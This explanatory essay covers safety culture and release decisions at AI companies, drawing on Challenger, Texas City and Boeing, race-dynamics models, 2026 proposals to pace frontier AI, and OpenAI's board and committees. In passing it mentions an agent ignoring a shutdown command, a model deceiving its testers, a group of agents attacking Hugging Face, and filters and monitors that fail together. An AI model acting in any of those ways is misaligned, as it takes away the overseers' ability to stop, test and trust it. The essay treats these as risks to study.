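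Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Thiokol's engineers also told the commission that on that evening they had to show it was not ready, and they couldn't. They had seen damage on both cold and warm flights, and their charts left out the flights with no damage. When the commission included those flights, damage was clearly more common at low temperatures. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

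When evidence is weak, the decision to release a model usually depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a filter fails in 3 of 20 long conversations. The sample is too small to prove that the model is dangerous, so a manager who requires proof of danger to delay the launch will release the model, while one who requires evidence that the filter works in long conversations will wait. Nobody can prove a model safe in every use, so a company that puts the burden on the launch team also has to say in advance how much evidence is enough.

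Vaughan argued that the Challenger managers broke no rules the night before the launch and believed they were acting reasonably, given the risks they had come to accept over years of flights. Many people instead think they knowingly gambled with lives to keep a schedule. If Vaughan is right, hiring more conscientious managers won't protect a company much. Someone has to compare current practice with the original standard at intervals, and it should be someone who did not approve the exceptions. Her account does not excuse the failure to tell the officials who gave the final approval about the objection. The objection stopped two levels below them, so they could not consider it, however well-meaning they were.

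### Good figures for the wrong hazard

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had run the tower too full in most of its recent start-ups, another deviation that had become normal. Although three workers died at the refinery in 2004, it recorded its lowest injury rate ever that year.

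A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker then examined all five of BP's American refineries. It reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken a decline in injury rates for evidence that it was controlling its major hazards. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails and boots while leaving its pressure gauges and alarms unrepaired.

Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, explains why an organisation can have one kind of safety without the other. In an individual accident, the person who makes the mistake is often the one who gets hurt, and the danger is easy to see. An organisational accident, such as a refinery explosion, happens only when gaps in many layers of protection line up. Those layers also hide the danger from the people they protect, who can easily stop fearing it. Reason argues that culture matters more for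 organisational accidents because only culture affects every layer at once.

Suppose a harmful request has to get past a model's training, a filter and a monitor, and each misses one such request in ten. If their misses are independent, one in a thousand gets through all three. If they all miss the same requests because the company put off the same repair in each, one in ten gets through. In that case, a company that multiplied the three failure rates together would underestimate the share of harmful requests getting through by a factor of 100.

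AI companies have equivalents of the injury rate, such as how often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests or how many complaints users make. These numbers are useful, but they mostly measure frequent, minor harms. A model can score well on both even if the company has barely tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether staff could stop an agent that ignores a shutdown command. People also put effort into visible measures because their careers depend on them. Reason gives the example of the Victorian navy, where captains won promotion by keeping their ships gleaming, and crews polished the watertight doors until they leaked.

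An executive who describes a company's safety culture may sincerely be describing only the part he sees. At Boeing, managers and engineers saw the company differently. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. As *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts, Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, though it differed on the airliner in ways that pilots did not know about. A congressional inquiry found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey of employees who did safety approval work on the regulator's behalf had felt undue pressure. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the US aviation regulator still found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

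### What researchers have measured

Researchers usually study safety culture by surveying staff about how seriously their organisation takes safety, a measure called safety climate. In a 2009 meta-analysis of about 90 workplace safety studies, Michael Christian and colleagues found that work groups with a better shared safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For individual workers' own perceptions of safety climate, the correlation was only about −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that safety climate is associated with roughly 15% of the variation in accidents between groups and 2% between individuals.

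A correlation between safety climate and injuries does not show which came first. A poor climate may lead to injuries, but a worker who has just seen a colleague hurt will also give the company a worse score. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues compared studies that measured climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted climate somewhat better than climate predicted injuries, although both links were modest. Some surveys also inflated the link by including questions that were partly about injuries. Of the things the surveys measured, staff's belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

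All of this evidence concerns injuries at work, which, as Texas City shows, can reveal little about rare disasters. Studying disasters directly is hard because there are so few. Suppose a frontier AI company with a good culture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and one with a bad culture has a 1 in 200 chance. If 12 companies operate for ten years, we would expect 0.12 disasters if all had good cultures and 0.6 if all had bad ones. In either case, the most likely number of disasters is zero, so a decade of data would probably not show the fivefold difference in risk.

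Other evidence is suggestive at best. Reason noted that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident differed by a factor of 42 between the safest and least safe airlines in 1995, and thought that culture explained most of the difference. But he did not measure the airlines' cultures, and their money, airports and regulators differed too. British Airways has better figures. After it introduced its reporting scheme, reports more than trebled in five years, while the number rated as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. We would expect this if reporting helped the airline fix problems, though the airline itself rated the risks.

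Counts of reported incidents can also mislead. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open nursing managers reported far more errors, possibly because staff hid fewer of them. If reported incidents at an AI company double after it improves its culture, an outsider could easily conclude that the company has become more dangerous.

### Perrow, Sagan and the charge of hindsight

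The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that culture could prevent the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that each step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. In his view, the only remedies are to redesign such a system or do without it.

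The Berkeley group replied by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control towers, which were complex and tightly coupled but rarely failed. Even if Perrow is right that accidents are inevitable in the long run, culture could still make a large difference by affecting whether one happens after ten years or after a thousand. He also did not count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, because people knew about the faulty part and flew anyway, which a better culture could have prevented.

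For AI, Perrow's argument is most useful as advice about design. A chatbot that gives one person bad advice is loosely coupled, because the error spreads only if that person acts on it. Thousands of agents that write code, run it and pass the results to one another are much closer to the systems Perrow feared. A company can slow them down, limit what they can access, or require a person's approval at certain steps. These measures make the system less capable, so managers will be tempted to rely on a careful culture instead, but Perrow's argument gives them a reason to adopt the measures anyway.

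The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, whose operators had every reason to be careful. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The alarm was a safety measure, but at another base somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the order to take off. Pilots began to move nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway before an officer stopped them. Sagan also argued that units protect their own interests, so they play down their failures and the organisation learns less than it should.

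Defenders of the high-reliability view can point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Sagan attributed much of this to luck, and the record does not settle the question. His argument about self-interest still applies to AI companies, because a product team that investigates its own failed launch has an incentive to find that little went wrong. Reason's separation of those who collect reports from those who punish makes people less afraid to report problems, but it does not help when the whole company would prefer not to know about them. This is an argument for using outside investigators.

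A more basic objection is that people infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find an ignored memo. The high-reliability studies have the opposite problem, because they selected organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common.

The only good answer to this charge is to measure culture before the outcome is known. The better studies of injuries do this, and surveys also preceded two disasters. Consultants who surveyed the Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion found that its workers were unusually afraid of a catastrophe, and Boeing's survey came before the 737 MAX crashes. These two surveys are weaker evidence than they seem, because we remember them for what happened next, and nobody has counted the refineries where workers were just as afraid and nothing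 exploded. The case for the practices themselves is stronger, since we don't need a theory of culture to see that a warning should reach the person who decides.

### What does not carry over to AI

Even hospitals, which have well-defined tasks and a long history of accidents, have found it hard to borrow safety methods from aviation and nuclear power. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, asked clinicians to identify hazards in their own work and propose solutions, because it was unclear how well these methods suit health care.

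David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, gives several reasons to expect that a safety culture will be harder to build at AI companies. A safety culture usually requires agreement about what the dangers are, and people in AI disagree about that. Most safety cultures depend on routines such as checklists and drills, which deal with known hazards. Workers also stay careful when they are in danger themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. AI companies inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers worry that their work could hurt anyone, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

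Rapid change makes it harder for AI companies to learn from past failures. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a fault reported by one crew can protect another crew ten years later. AI companies replace their models within months, and a lesson about how one model fails may not hold for the next. Lessons about the organisation last longer, because if a warning about one model went to the wrong manager, a warning about the next model probably will too.

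The analogy also fails for deliberate misuse. In Reason's model, an accident happens when gaps in the defences line up by chance. An attacker looks for the gaps, tries thousands of combinations and tells others what worked, so someone may exploit a gap on the day of release even if it would rarely matter in an accident. Airlines and nuclear plants also face sabotage, but they do not give the public direct access to the controls. Reporting and just treatment of staff still help a company find its weaknesses, but it also needs people to attack its systems before release.

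*Unsafe at any AUC* argues against treating AI as exceptional, and its best evidence comes from the technology industry itself. In site reliability engineering, a discipline developed at Google, a team agrees in advance how much downtime a service may have. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the team postpones new features. Executives can override the rule, but they have to explain why in writing and their reputation suffers. So software companies can accept delays to stay within a limit they set themselves, even when customers are waiting.

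But an error budget assumes that some failure is acceptable. A company could reasonably set one for rude answers or false refusals, but not for help with mass murder. Keeping a service running is also good for business, and the paper acknowledges that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation. The paper also excludes disasters caused by AI itself or by hypothetical future systems, so its claim that AI is not exceptional does not extend to a model that deceives its testers, which has no counterpart in a refinery.

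Manheim recommends looking for risks before they cause harm, through risk analysis, audits and deliberate attacks on a company's own systems. One method that needs no accident history is the premortem. Before launch, the team imagines that the release has already gone badly wrong, and each member writes down why. This lets people raise doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal, but it can identify only the failures that someone on the team can imagine.

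## Why company leaders release early

Even if a premortem convinces everyone present that a launch is dangerous, company leaders may still go ahead, under two separate pressures. An early launch earns the company money while much of the harm falls on other people, and a company that waits can lose customers to a rival. Courts or lawmakers could make the company pay for more of the harm, but that would not stop a rival from launching first and taking its customers.

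### Who pays for the harm

In the earlier example, four more weeks of work on safeguards would prevent $300 million of expected harm and cost $200 million in lost benefits. Suppose the company would have earned that whole $200 million as profit. If it had to pay for all the harm, waiting would leave it $100 million better off, so it would wait. Under the delay rule, waiting is also the right choice for the public.

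Now suppose the company expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Waiting saves it $30 million and costs it $200 million, so it releases the model. If s is the share of the harm that it pays for, it waits only when

s × $300 million > $200 million

so it would have to bear more than two thirds of the harm. Nobody at the company needs to be callous for this to happen. A finance team that counts only the company's own money can add everything up correctly and still recommend the wrong date.

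How much of the harm a company pays for depends largely on who gets hurt. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank can sue under its contract and take its business elsewhere. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have dealt with the company, and it would have to prove in court that the company's carelessness contributed to the attack. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. Whatever a court orders, a $500 billion company can cover at most a quarter of the damage from a $2 trillion disaster, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

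### When a rival is ready to launch

Suppose that waiting would also lose the company $150 million of business to a rival, bringing the total cost of delay to $350 million. That is more than all the harm the delay would prevent, so the company releases the model even if it is fully liable. The public doesn't lose the $150 million, because the rival earns it, so the company's calculation can differ from the public's even under a perfect liability law.

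If the rival is in the same position and each company is fully liable for the harm its own model causes, the company faces the choices below. The figures are the company's gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with both launching now.

| | The rival launches now | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The company launches now | 0 | +150 |
| The company waits | −50 | +100 |

The company is $50 million better off launching, whatever its rival does. The rival can make the same calculation, so both launch, although each would be $100 million better off if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to America's AI companies, none of which could risk slowing down alone.

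An agreement to wait would solve this problem, but only for companies that bear most of the harm they cause. A company that bears 10% of the harm saves $30 million by waiting together with its rival but loses $200 million in profit, so it has no financial reason to sign.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

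Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, µ, is larger. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, doing so seldom changes who wins.

The three then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the reasoning goes like this:

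1. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n.
4. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). If that comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

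They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
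| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

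Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Real AI companies are closer to this case than to ignorance, since they publish their test scores and compete closely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

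A later model gives some reason to doubt that a race always calls for regulation. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), developers choose between working safely and cutting corners to go faster. A developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Suppose cutting corners doubles a developer's speed, and the prize for finishing first is far larger than anything earned on the way. Developers as a group then do better by working safely once the chance of disaster exceeds 50%, and they tend to choose safety without regulation once it exceeds about 83%. Regulation therefore helps only between those two figures. But the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. If it included harm to the public, regulation would start to help at a lower risk.

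Neither paper tests its model against decisions that real companies made, so the percentages are not forecasts. The assumption of a single winner is doubtful in today's market, where the second-place company still earns a lot and can try again in a few months. That should make companies less desperate to win than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Their model would fit better if AI systems began to build their own successors, because a small lead might then become permanent.

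### Money, shares and launch dates

The sums at stake in 2026 are large enough to make a few weeks matter. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two consecutive profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Quartz reports that Amodei used the word "trap" in a January 2026 essay to describe the trillions of dollars that AI could bring in.

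Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its managers now also face pressure from a daily share price. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company without public shareholders still has to satisfy investors, but their disappointment doesn't show up in a public share price.

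Employees have a financial stake as well. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Shares can make people careful if they have to hold them for years, because they would lose money in a disaster. But an engineer who can sell a few months after a launch may profit from it before anyone discovers that it was a mistake. A safety lead who asks for a delay usually owns shares too, as do the colleagues she has to persuade.

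Some companies seem to have timed launches around a rival's schedule. OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had felt pressure to finish the safety tests in a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Close release dates alone are much weaker evidence that one company was reacting to another. Anthropic released two models on 9 November 2026, and Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models on 18 November, but when companies launch something every few weeks, their releases will often fall close together by chance.

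Boards could counter some of this by tying executives' pay to safety. After a US government review criticised its security in 2024, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Whether this works depends on what the board measures. At the Texas City refinery, the bonus plan's only safety measure was the injury rate, so it rewarded managers for a figure that hid the danger. If an AI company paid its executives for a low number of reported incidents, they would have a reason to discourage reports. Paying them for finishing the agreed tests before launch would be safer, because they would get the money whether or not the tests found problems.

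### What a company gains by being careful

Some pressures favour delay. A company whose product breaks its business customers' systems will lose contracts, so it has a strong reason to fix an agent that deletes records, but a much weaker one to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

Recruitment may matter more, because the best researchers can choose where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies nearly always take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

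In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice just to show they would fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the capabilities race, which is not worth doing if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, admitting that a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

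Concern for reputation restrains AI companies less than it restrains airlines. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. As long as that is true, an AI company can recover quickly from a bad launch.

Liability could be stronger if following regulations didn't shield companies from it. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed every AI regulation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In the worked example, this would raise the company's share of the harm, but a cautious company would still lose $150 million of business to its rival.

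Companies do sometimes delay a release even when waiting weakens their competitive position. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. That estimate comes from a company that benefits from seeming careful, but four months is a long delay when competitors are so close.

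### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, some of them from chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Leaving that out made the letter easier to sign, and signing it did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

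In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September Amodei published a more definite plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within a year. An extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

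1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This was a sensible place to start in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company will wait only if it can find out whether its rival is waiting too. Evaluators inside both companies could report this.

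In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for laws to slow the pace. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, during which it still uses the new model for safety work. Parekh (*AI*, 2026), commenting on the essay, points out the gap between 14 days and the proposed legal minimum. We would expect such a gap from a company that fears losing ground to rivals, because a law would make them wait too.

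OpenAI's proposals use capability thresholds instead of waiting periods. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki put the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for its successor, GPT-4. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. He asked developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say where the limit should be or when it should start.

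The measure needs work before rivals could rely on it. David Manheim explains one problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Models split text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 12. A model that splits the passage into 12 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 15 scores 0.8 and seems far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that companies would have to agree on how to compare their figures. He also notes that some methods, such as letting a model reason step by step, make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

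Infobae also reports that he admitted that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and companies that want to agree on a common limit have to reveal how close they are to it. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

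On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared standards limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could change as safety methods improve. Before a model passed each agreed threshold, its developer would have to show that the safeguards were good enough. They also wrote that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that the company could not know whether its rivals applied comparable standards. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, notes that the post does not specify who would enforce the limits.

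### Objections to a joint slowdown

The Trump administration considers the race with China more important than slowing down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. In late September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, but it relies on self-regulation, and he called it "morally binding". The argument about China has some force, since a slowdown that bound only American companies would shrink their lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that, and a two-year delay would use up all of it.

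In June 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that safe development happens in the open and accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that openly released models are safer because many people can inspect them and no single company controls them. Both men had commercial reasons for these views, as Amodei has for his. Openness helps outsiders find flaws, but a company can't take back an open model if someone finds a serious flaw in it.

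Other critics suspect that the leaders want to keep their lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and thinks the industry should not be left to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Whether they would depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei wants them to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a weaker model could keep working while the leaders waited. Once it caught up, though, it would face the same costs, which the leaders could pay more easily.

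Tech Trenches doubts that the voluntary measures achieve much. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It has kept releasing products in the meantime, though it is holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement. Investors may not mind a delay, but a major share index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, which would have pushed the price up anyway.

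Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to delay a release, even if they all want to. It generally forbids rivals to restrict supply by agreement, and from a customer's point of view a joint delay does that. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop certain work and notify the other developers, who would then pause too. A pause tied to a test result would be easier to defend than an agreed launch date, but a court could still ask whether the rivals had needed to act together.

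Amodei prefers a law that applies to every frontier company because it would avoid the antitrust problem and also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* predicts that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections will revive efforts to pass AI safety rules. Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto them, so for now each company has to decide how long to wait without knowing what its rivals will do.

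## Who can stop a release

A few people usually decide whether to release a system or wait, and a written policy may give the safety team less control over that decision than it seems to. If someone else can approve a release that the head of safety has rejected, the rejection can't prevent it. Before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, refused to sign the launch recommendation, and a Thiokol vice president signed it instead.

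### Four kinds of power

"Oversight" of a release can mean any of these powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommend against the release | Ignore the advice |
| Delaying | Hold the release until someone resolves a concern | Declare the concern resolved |
| Vetoing | Refuse, with nobody else able to approve | Change the rules or replace the holder |
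| Dismissing the chief executive | Replace the person who decides | Force the board to take the chief executive back |

A formal veto over a release works only if the policy names the person or committee that holds it, because each person can leave a shared duty to someone else. The holder also needs test results directly from the people who ran the tests. If the product team summarizes the results instead, it chooses which ones the holder sees, even if it doesn't mean to hide anything.

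Pay and job security also affect whether someone will stop a release. Suppose a head of safety owns $10 million of company shares and expects a delay to lower their price by 5%. She would expect to lose $500,000 by delaying the release, and might also lose her job if the chief executive can dismiss her. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers who had raised safety concerns. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* relays the company's denial that the concerns were the reason, but the researchers' former colleagues cannot easily check this.

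Whoever has the power to stop a release also needs time to use it. If a committee gets the results on Friday for a Monday launch, and rerunning a suspicious test takes four days, it has to either stop the launch on weak evidence or let it go ahead before the rerun is finished. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Anyone who overrides a pause should also have to record their name and reasons before the release.

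Finally, the power to stop a release needs a track record. A committee that has never blocked a release may have reviewed only safe models, or it may have learned that refusing is futile.

### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes several lapses in how the companies used it. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

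At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but in 2024 it acknowledged small trials of an early version. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he did not confirm Altman's account.

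Nobody has shown that these lapses hurt anyone, and Hagey's account comes partly from people who had fallen out with Altman. But the directors learned of the Indian test by luck, and if Hagey's account is right, they could not rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety review had taken place.

### The removal of Sam Altman

Formally, OpenAI's directors had more power than most boards. They ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and they had no duty to increase investors' profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman. The board's stated reason, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

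The directors gave staff and investors little further explanation. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned five days after his removal. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

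Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

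The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But the episode does not show whether a board can stop a dangerous launch, because the directors were not trying to stop one.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows the limits of a board's formal power. The directors could legally dismiss him, but they could not make staff work for his successor or prevent Microsoft from hiring them. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody to build its models or keep them secure. A pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and investors had one too.

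Money was one cause, but many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board gave them few reasons to take its side. The board might have held out longer if it had explained its evidence and prepared a successor. But Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Staff could also use the same leverage for safety, since a company would find it just as hard to replace 700 people who refused to release a model.

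### OpenAI's committees today

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) reports that Altman was one of the committee's leaders and that it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

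When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured stronger powers for its safety committee. The committee can now require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. Under the same terms, Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board and attends the business's board meetings only as an observer.

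The committee has a power close to a veto, but it does not make the ordinary decisions. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision afterwards.

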